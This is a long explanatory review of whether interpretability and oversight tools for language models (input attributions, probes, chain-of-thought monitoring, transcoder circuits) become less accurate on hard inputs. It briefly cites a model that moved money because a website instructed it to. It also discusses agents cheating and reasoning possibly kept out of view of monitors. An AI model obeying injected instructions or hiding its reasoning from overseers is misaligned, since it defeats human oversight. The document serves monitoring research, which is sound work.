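# Do AI explanation tools fail on the hard inputs where oversight matters most?

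## What does it mean for an explanation tool to fail on a hard input?

A large language model computes its answer through billions of numerical operations that no person can follow directly. People who oversee these models therefore use explanation tools, meaning any method meant to show why a model produced an output. Demand for these tools has grown as companies run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common practice to have a second model read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The report also finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

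The tools fall into three families, and long multiplication illustrates each. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny two-layer language model that multiplies pairs of four-digit numbers. A smaller problem, 12 × 34 = 408, is enough to show what they did.

*Attribution* assigns shares of an output to parts of the input or to components inside the model. Bai and colleagues randomly changed one input digit in multiplication problems and measured how much the model's score for each answer digit moved, using 1,000 samples for every pairing of input digit and answer digit. For example, changing 34 × 12 to 54 × 12 changes the product from 408 to 648, so the scores for the first two answer digits should move and the score for the final 8 should not. In a comparison model that could not multiply, the scores for the middle answer digits did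 not respond to input digits that should affect them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to detect some property. In long multiplication, the useful property is the running sum of each column:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. For the tens column of 12 × 34, the running sum is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model has to output 0 and carry 1. Bai and colleagues' probe used a single list of weights to estimate $\hat{c}_k$ from the model's activations. Its estimates were much more accurate on the model that could multiply than on the one that could not.

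*Self-explanation* is a model's own account of its reasoning. When the account comes before the answer, as in "12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408", researchers call it a chain of thought (CoT). Overseers care about cases where a model misbehaves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of models that stated their misbehaviour in their reasoning, including one whose reasoning included "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

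### Kinds of difficulty

"Hard" has at least four meanings in this literature. An input can be long or intricate, with many digits, clauses or steps. A task can be hard for the model under study (*model-relative difficulty*), which researchers usually measure by the model's error rate. The person or model checking an answer can have trouble judging whether it is right (*overseer-relative difficulty*). And inputs can differ from the data used to build or test the tool (*distribution shift*).

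The multiplication model shows how much these can differ. Bai and colleagues began its training with the worked steps written out, then removed some of the steps in each round until only the question and the answer remained. It ended up multiplying four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy without writing out any reasoning. A model of the same size trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, so the difficulty of a problem for a model depends heavily on how it was trained. Neither result helps a person judge whether "4,738 × 6,291 = 29,806,758" is correct. A person can check little more than the last digit and the rough size by eye, but can check the whole answer at once with a calculator. Five-digit numbers would be a distribution shift for the model and for any probe trained on its activations, but they would be about as hard for the overseer to check as four-digit numbers.

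A person, by contrast, can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute or so, but sudoku questions were hard for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. It got 31% of 534 sudoku questions right, compared with 100% of 500 arithmetic questions, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a write-up of tests run in September 2026.

Even human notions of difficulty vary. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six: school grade level, an expert's rating, the type of cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They added a seventh measure, based on how much training data a model needs before it gets an item right, and cautioned that human and model-based hardness may not correlate strongly. Model accuracy fell on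 the harder items under all seven measures, which suggests they are related, but sorting questions by one does not necessarily sort them by the others.

Model-relative difficulty is the easiest kind to measure at scale. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) measures it by applying item response theory to the answers of thousands of language models. This statistical method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Overseer-relative difficulty is harder to measure, because it requires people to judge answers and a trusted key to check their judgments against. Hase and colleagues note that even PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of objective questions wrong in some specialised areas of physics. The *scalable oversight problem* is how to train a model well when nobody can easily tell whether its outputs are correct.

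### Measures of explanation quality

Suppose the silent multiplier could also write, and that after reaching 29,806,758 it produced a page of long multiplication. Every line is correct and easy to follow, but deleting the page would not change the answer. The page is a good explanation if we measure correctness and clarity, and a poor one if we measure whether the answer depended on it.

*Reliance* is how much the answer changes when someone alters or removes the written reasoning, and *legibility* is whether a reader can follow the text. The neat page scores zero for reliance and full marks for legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade legibility from 0 to 4. Under its rubric, text can count as legible even when the reasoning is confused or gives no clue to the final answer, so a high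 score is no evidence that the text played any part in the computation.

*Disclosure* is whether the written reasoning mentions an influence known to have changed the answer. Researchers usually add the influence themselves so that they know what it is. They insert a hint that points to one option of a multiple-choice question, find the cases where the model switches to that option, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

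*Coverage* is the share of a model's computation that an explanation of its internals accounts for. A diagram of the multiplier that left out the components handling the carries would have a coverage problem, even if the rest of it were accurate. Emmons and colleagues use "coverage" to mean whether a chain of thought contains every step a reader would need to reach the answer, but "completeness" is a safer name for that property. The neat page is complete in this sense, although it accounts for none of what the model did.

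*Detection accuracy* measures how well a probe or monitor picks out the cases an overseer cares about, such as those in which an agent cheated, without testing any claim about mechanism. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Monitorability* is a related property of the system being monitored. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it broadly as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A drop in detection accuracy is not enough to establish what caused it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three possible causes: the chain of thought omits the relevant information, contains it in a form nobody can easily understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still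 gets the prediction wrong. Each needs a different fix, and there is no obvious reason why difficulty should affect them equally.

Much of the literature uses the single word "faithfulness" for several of these measures. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the output. Nobody can observe this directly because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers therefore test for some consequence that a faithful explanation should have and report the result as faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) lists several such tests. One checks whether the explanation mentions a planted hint. Another inserts words that flip the answer and checks whether the explanation reflects them. A third compares the parts of the input that drove the answer with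 the parts that drove the reasoning text. A fourth makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) criticised the field for treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and called for a graded one. Grading helps only if faithfulness has a single scale, and later evidence suggests it has several. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models using a measure of how much the answer changed when the chain of thought was removed. The model already known to be better at verbalising what influenced it showed less reliance on its chain of thought. The paper treats this as a defect of the measure, but it is at least as plausible that reliance and disclosure are different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that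 trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric and then scored them on others, supports this second reading. It concludes that the metrics capture distinct facets of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

Internal explanations have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many thousands of simpler features, which a language model then labels in words. *DECODE* (2026) reports that different metrics can give conflicting results for the same label, and that the scores also depend on how well the autoencoder split up the activations. A finding that "faithfulness falls on hard inputs" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

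### The two rival claims

The pessimistic claim is that explanation tools work less well on tasks where overseers are least able to check the answers independently. The strongest form of this claim could hold even if the tools work well on average. Overseers who can verify an answer hardly need an explanation of it and can often notice when the explanation is wrong, but they lose both advantages on tasks they cannot check. Researchers also tend to validate tools on tasks with known answers, so a tool could do very well in validation and then do worse on other tasks without anyone being able to tell. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* comes close to this claim in its abstract, which reports that illegibility rises with question difficulty and suggests that monitoring may be less reliable "precisely when most needed".

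The optimistic claim is that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. A hard enough task therefore creates *necessity*, meaning the model cannot reach its answer without writing out reasoning, which people can understand by default. They add that other reasoning, possibly the incriminating part, may stay out of the text, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. The argument also covers only self-explanation, so it gives no assurance about attribution or probes.

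These claims can both be true because they use "hard" in different senses. The necessity claim is about tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the pessimistic claim is about tasks the overseer can't check. The worrying tasks are those the overseer can't check but the model can do without writing, such as four-digit multiplication when the overseer is a person with no calculator. Such tasks now extend beyond arithmetic. In the same September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra answered 89% of 188 graduate-level science questions correctly with no written reasoning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of these tasks there are and how fast their number is growing. Korbak and colleagues themselves expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning in their activations.

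### Accuracy as a stand-in for difficulty

Most experiments need a simple way to separate hard questions from easy ones, and the model's own accuracy is the easiest measure to use. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) calls defining a task's intrinsic difficulty "non-trivial" and then assumes that lower accuracy means higher difficulty. But questions with low accuracy differ from questions with high accuracy in several ways at once. The model gets more of them wrong, it is probably less confident on them, and their subject matter is probably rarer in the training data. If explanations look worse on these questions, any of these differences could be the reason. A wrong answer may have no sound reasoning behind it, in which case a muddled explanation could be accurate.

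*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) shows how easily failure can be confused with task complexity. The study correlated the quality of models' reasoning about programming tasks with their failure rates. In its hard set, less complete reasoning went with more failures (a weak rank correlation of −0.219), and the study presents this as a negative relation between task complexity and reasoning quality. Testing whether reasoning has more gaps on hard tasks than on easy ones would require comparing completeness between the two sets.

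Emmons and colleagues address this by grading only correct answers, on the grounds that a hard task can confuse a model and contaminate the score. This removes one confound but introduces a milder one. If a model solves a tenth of a hard test, that tenth is presumably the part it found easiest, plus some lucky guesses if the test is multiple choice. Their rubric allows for guessing. If the model states in its chain of thought that it picked an option at random, the chain of thought gets full marks for completeness.

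Other stand-ins for difficulty also have defects. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* also measures difficulty by the average length of the reasoning that GPT-3.5 writes for a task, so it would be circular to use that measure to report that hard tasks produce longer reasoning. Models' own difficulty ratings do not help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. A cleaner design varies something built into the task, such as the number of reasoning steps, and compares only correct answers, though more steps usually also mean a longer text to explain.

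### Datasets that recur

Five question sets come up repeatedly in the experiments.

- **GSM8K**: US grade-school mathematics word problems with a numerical answer. Hase and colleagues count problems with two or three solution steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard.
- **MMLU**: multiple-choice questions across dozens of school, university and professional subjects, some of which come in both high-school and college versions.
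- **GPQA**: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search does not easily give the answer; "Diamond" is a more carefully vetted subset.
- **BIG-Bench Hard**: 23 varied reasoning tasks, chosen in 2022 because language models had not yet beaten the average human rater on them.
- **ZebraLogic**: logic-grid puzzles of the "who owns the zebra?" type, which a program generates at any chosen size, so that researchers can raise the complexity without changing the kind of problem.

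## Do input attributions get less accurate on complex or unfamiliar inputs?

Input attributions score each word, sentence or pixel of an input, and these scores could be less accurate on hard inputs for two reasons. Parts of a complex input may matter only in combination, which separate scores cannot express. On an unfamiliar input, the model may respond so erratically that no short list of important words describes its behavior well. Combinations do make simple attributions less accurate, although the loss of accuracy does not grow steadily with the length of the input. The evidence on unfamiliar data is inconclusive, largely because the usual test of an attribution also becomes unreliable on such data.

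### How the methods assign credit

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment model gives the sentence a score $f$ for "positive", and that score can be divided among the six words in several ways.

A *gradient* method measures how fast the score changes when each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) changes very slightly. This is cheap, but if the model is already certain, tiny changes barely move the score and every word can look unimportant. *Integrated gradients* gets around this by starting from a blank baseline $x'$, often all zeros, and adding up the gradients on a straight path to the real input $x$:

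$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

*Occlusion* is a simpler method that deletes one word and records how far the score drops. It goes wrong when two words carry the same information. In "a superb, wonderful film", deleting either adjective hardly changes the score, so both get almost no credit.

*Shapley values*, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by deleting words in every possible combination. The credit for word $i$ is

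$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ remain. The fraction makes this an average over all the orders in which someone could add the words one at a time. Six words have 64 subsets but thirty have more than a billion, so the popular SHAP method estimates the values from a sample.

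A *local linear surrogate*, such as LIME, also deletes random sets of words and records the score each time. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which words remain, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each word's slope in this formula is its attribution.

These methods all give each word a single score. Kang and colleagues note that in the example sentence, such methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together.

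### The cost of ignoring combinations

Suppose a model approves a contract only if all $k$ required clauses are present. Its output is the AND of $k$ bits, $f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k$, where $x_i$ is 1 if clause $i$ is present and 0 if it is deleted. If we delete each clause with probability one half, how much of the variation in the output can the best linear explanation capture?

The output is 1 with probability $2^{-k}$, so its variance is $2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})$. The best slope for each clause is its covariance with the output divided by its own variance. Since $f x_i = f$, the covariance is $2^{-k} - \tfrac{1}{2}2^{-k} = 2^{-k-1}$, and the variance of a fair bit is $\tfrac14$, which gives a slope of $2^{1-k}$. The bits are independent, so each one explains a variance of $(2^{1-k})^2 \times \tfrac14 = 2^{-2k}$, and together they explain $k$ times that:

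$$R^2 = \frac{k\,2^{-2k}}{2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})} = \frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

This is 67% for two clauses, 16% for five and 1% for ten. More computing power doesn't help, because no linear formula does better.

The 1% is specific to this example and is not an estimate for real models. With ten clauses, only one deletion pattern in 1,024 leaves the output at 1, so a constant guess of 0 is nearly always right and the output varies very little. If each clause survives with probability $q$ instead of one half, the linear share becomes $kq^{k-1}(1-q)/(1-q^k)$, which is 59% for ten clauses and $q=0.9$. Real models also seem to combine fewer parts at once. Kang and colleagues found that the important interactions usually involved fewer than five inputs. An explanation that included a single term for "all ten clauses present" would be exactly right, so the example counts only against explanations that give each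 part one number.

The same example shows how methods can give different numbers without any of them making a mistake. With five clauses, all present, they assign these credits:

| Method | Credit per clause | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 1 |
| Linear surrogate, all deletion patterns weighted equally | 0.06 | 0.31 |

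An overseer who sees 0.2 might conclude that deleting one clause would lower the score by a fifth, when it would lower it to zero. A model that averaged the five bits would get the same Shapley values.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are *complete* (the credits add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value) and *linear* (if the inputs don't interact, each gets the credit it would get alone), including SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input would raise the output. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule for inferring the answer from the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

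Two loan models with income as their only input show why. In the first, the score rises steadily with income, reaching 0.6 at $60,000 and continuing to rise. In the second, the score peaks at $50,000 and has fallen back to 0.6 by $60,000. A complete method must credit income with the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. If the baseline score is zero in both models, income gets a credit of 0.6 in each for an applicant earning $60,000, but a raise would help the applicant only under the first model.

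Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are well behaved enough for attributions to work. They trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets, then checked whether attributions could identify which direction to change an input and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler local methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The paper recommends that users with a specific question answer it by querying the model repeatedly.

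However, the theorem is weak evidence about how accuracy changes with difficulty, because flexible models lack its guarantee on easy inputs as much as on hard ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for extremely simple functions, using a single group of correlated inputs. To avoid this problem, it also proposes giving credit to groups of inputs, which it says "never fails", instead of to each input separately.

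### Deletion tests and their flaw

Researchers usually test an attribution by deleting words. *Sufficiency* is how well the model's prediction survives when only the top-ranked words remain. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the prediction weakens when those words are gone. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, define them, for a text $x$, a predicted label $\hat y$ and a set of top-ranked words $R$, as

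$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

If a model is 95% sure that a review is positive from the full text, 90% sure from the top words alone and 60% sure from the remaining words, sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.35. Both scores are rescaled using the model's response to a blank input, then averaged over cut-offs from the top 2% of words to the top 50%.

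But deletion produces text like "Her never to", which probably never appeared in the model's training data, so the model's response reflects both the lost information and the strangeness of what is left. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing on altered inputs that still resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining faithfulness so that a deletion test counts only if the model was trained on similar deletions.

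*ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement by other text and found that switching between them changed faithfulness scores by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the attributions did worse than random ones. Replacement is also imperfect, since the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones.

Chat models raise two problems that classifiers don't. They may refuse to answer a garbled prompt, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, and they can answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions on generated text and found that comprehensiveness was limited for every method, because models could produce plausible text without the deleted sentences. This could distort any comparison between easy and hard questions. A model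 is more likely to have memorised a famous fact than an obscure one, so deleting the source would hurt its answer more on the obscure question. The attribution would then score higher on that question even if it were no more accurate.

### Interactions and length in language models

Kang and colleagues ran a calculation close to the AND one on real models. They masked random sets of words or sentences, about half the text each time, and measured how much of the variance in the model's score an explanation predicted over 10,000 masks. Their SPEX method searches for the few most important combinations, while the linear methods treat each part separately. The tasks were film reviews, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia sentences) and DROP (questions that involve counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph).

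| Task | Length | Best linear method | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Task type affected the linear methods' accuracy more than length did. They did well on short reviews and badly on short questions that require combining facts. As texts got longer, the methods got worse on the reviews but better on the other two tasks. No HotpotQA question needs more than three sentences, and an AND of three bits would give a linear share of 43%, which is within the observed range. This match may be a coincidence, since the model's score on this task is a log-probability rather than a yes or no. The models were small (a DistilBERT classifier and a three-billion-parameter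 Llama). Each length group also contained different texts, so something other than length could explain the differences.

SPEX was more accurate in every row, but its accuracy fell between the shortest and longest texts on all three tasks and its lead shrank. Part of the fall could be due to too few model runs. Their number grew only from about 16,000 for the shortest texts to 43,000 for the longest, while the number of possible combinations grew much faster. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a later version, ProxySPEX, achieves similar accuracy with a tenth of the runs. It also reports that researchers still find complex combinations of words or phrases hard to interpret, so the more accurate explanation may be less useful to an overseer.

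However, attributions to combinations of words can be informative. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley heads *away* from the five people, and the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling", and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

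Newer methods can handle much longer inputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied real failures by small Qwen3 models, including agent tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark that averaged 12,374 tokens (words or word pieces). Its method takes the first wrong token in an answer and a correct alternative, then traces the difference between their scores back through the model's layers to the input. In one case, a model used a comma after being told not to. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in the smallest model, but it did in a larger one.

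In most of the failures Tan and colleagues analysed on GAIA2, instruction following and coding, attribution over the input words was enough to show what had gone wrong. But on mathematics problems averaging only 116 tokens, a substantial share of failures stayed unexplained even after they traced the influence through the model's internal layers. One model had correctly reached $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit, an arithmetic slip that knowing which prompt words mattered does little to explain.

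These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Tan and colleagues analysed only failures where swapping a single token corrected the model, which left 17% to 21% of cases on three of the benchmarks and 41% on mathematics. This would exclude mistakes that build up over many steps, which are presumably common on hard tasks. The researchers also judged for themselves whether an attribution explained a failure, which measures whether it made sense to them more than whether it was correct.

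Attribution is also harder when models write out their reasoning, because the prompt affects the answer partly through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence through the intermediate text. This beat direct attribution by 16% on average in deletion tests on mathematics, and by 11% on two other datasets. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the whole response fixed, masks parts of the prompt and divides the change in the response's score among the masked tokens. This measures how strongly the prompt supports the words the model wrote, but an overseer might also want to know what the model would have written if the prompt had been different.

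### Unfamiliar data

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected attributions to get worse outside a model's training domain. They trained BERT classifiers on six sets of reviews and tested each on its own domain and two others. For example, a classifier trained on Yelp reviews had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 96.9 on Yelp reviews but 86.8 on short film-review sentences. They compared five attribution methods with a random ranking of the words.

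Of the 60 comprehensiveness scores on unfamiliar data, 41 were higher than the same method's score on familiar data. But the random ranking's scores also rose, which shouldn't happen with a good measure of explanation quality. Scores most likely rose because predictions on unfamiliar text are fragile, and deleting almost anything disturbs them. On average, integrated gradients rose from 0.23 on familiar data to 0.26 on unfamiliar data, while the random ranking rose from 0.18 to 0.22, so the lead of integrated gradients shrank from about 0.05 to 0.04. The best method, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, led the random ranking by 0.21 on familiar data and 0.23 on unfamiliar data. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend always reporting the random baseline. Relative to that baseline, scores neither clearly declined nor clearly improved.

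Averages over a whole test set can also hide groups of inputs with bad explanations. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LIME's linear formula gave the same prediction as the model it was explaining, for people of different sexes or races. On law-school data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average when the model was a neural network, but only 2.0 points below when it was a logistic regression, which is already nearly linear. The gap was larger for the neural network on all four datasets, though on two it stayed under one point. This fits the idea that linear explanations are less accurate when the model is complicated. It is weaker evidence about hard inputs, because the groups were defined by demographics, not difficulty, and the worst-served group was not always the smallest.

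### Do methods disagree more on hard inputs?

If two methods rank the words of an input differently, an overseer has to choose between them without knowing which is right. In 68% of responses in a user study in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), participants judged that a pair of explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that compute the same quantity with the same baseline and the same kind of deletion. The credits of 1 and 0.2 in the contract example do not meet that condition.

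A drop in agreement from easy to hard inputs would be more worrying, and Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) looked for one in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly after all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. Across four datasets, the average correlation between four attribution methods ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 on easy texts, 0.36 to 0.50 on ambiguous texts and 0.30 to 0.40 on hard texts. Agreement was lower on hard texts than on easy ones in only one dataset, by 0.01.

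Their explanation is that an easy text contains so much evidence for the right label that small changes have no effect, so gradient-based methods have almost nothing to measure, while near the decision boundary every word affects the result. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran the same method repeatedly on the same prediction and found partly the opposite, with results generally varying more when the model was uncertain. But explanations of confident predictions could be as unstable as random rankings, and the paper suggests a similar reason, that the attribution scores are so small that slight noise reorders them. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a confident prediction has a stable explanation.

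Attributions are also less reliable when they score very small parts of an input. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared attributions across random seeds and found that, for small slices of audio, agreement was below 50% on most tasks even with the most reliable method, integrated gradients. Masking whole words worked acceptably, but only on tasks where the answer depended on particular words.

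How a model is trained can affect agreement more than how difficult the text is. Jukić and colleagues retrained their models with a penalty that kept the internal representation of each word close to its original embedding. On one sentiment dataset, this raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.57 on easy texts and from 0.30 to 0.55 on hard texts, with almost no loss of accuracy.

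## Do circuits and sparse features account for less of a model's computation on hard inputs?

Input attributions show which words mattered, while circuit methods are meant to show what the model did with those words by tracing its intermediate steps. These methods probably account for less of the computation when a prompt needs many internal steps or contains unusual text. Most of the evidence for this comes from researchers' experience using the methods, because the scores they publish are mostly averages over ordinary text.

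### Features in place of neurons

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position with a large set of neurons. Most neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

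Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to undo this by rewriting a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Here $f$ lists how active each feature is. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises having many features active at once. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activations that the features miss. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. Overseers can also feed features into detectors, but whether a detector still works on new data is a separate question.

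An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not the computation that led to it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that each autoencoder feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, which makes it hard to trace how one feature affects the next through an MLP layer. A *transcoder* avoids this by using a few active features to predict the layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

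*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

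### Drawing and scoring a graph

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction, called an *error node*, wherever the transcoder gets a layer's output wrong. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

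With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. An *attribution graph* shows the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs, with these effects as arrows between them. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. By default it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

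*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento".

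An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, so tracing influence backward stops there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure coverage. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

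Suppose "Austin" gets 90% of its influence from a Texas feature and 10% from an error node, and the Texas feature gets 80% from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Completeness gives credit for each link separately, so it is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 1.9 = 85%.

### How losses compound

Replacement scores should fall as chains get longer. If each step of an explanation keeps 95% of the computation, then

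$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

so ten steps keep 60% and fifty keep 8%. Keeping 80% over fifty steps would require each step to keep 99.6%.

This assumes that every step loses the same share of what reaches it, regardless of what happened at the other steps. Real losses could reduce average coverage less if they tend to fall on the same prompts. In the extreme case, the transcoder fails at every step on 5% of prompts and loses nothing on the rest. Average coverage then stays at 95% however long the chain is, but the 5% of prompts where it fails have no explanation at all.

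Parallel routes can also help, and Lindsey and colleagues found several on almost every prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, although the model's own explanation, when requested, is that it carried the 1. A second route to the same conclusion gives an overseer another chance to find a path that can be followed all the way through, but it does not increase the share of the computation that the graph covers.

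There are also reasons to expect larger losses than in the toy calculation. In an uncorrected replacement model, each layer passes on slightly wrong values, so the next layer works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steps that involve unfamiliar concepts probably lose more, and if each step keeps 90%, ten steps keep only 35%. Even with the corrections in place, the replacement model diverged from the original when Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

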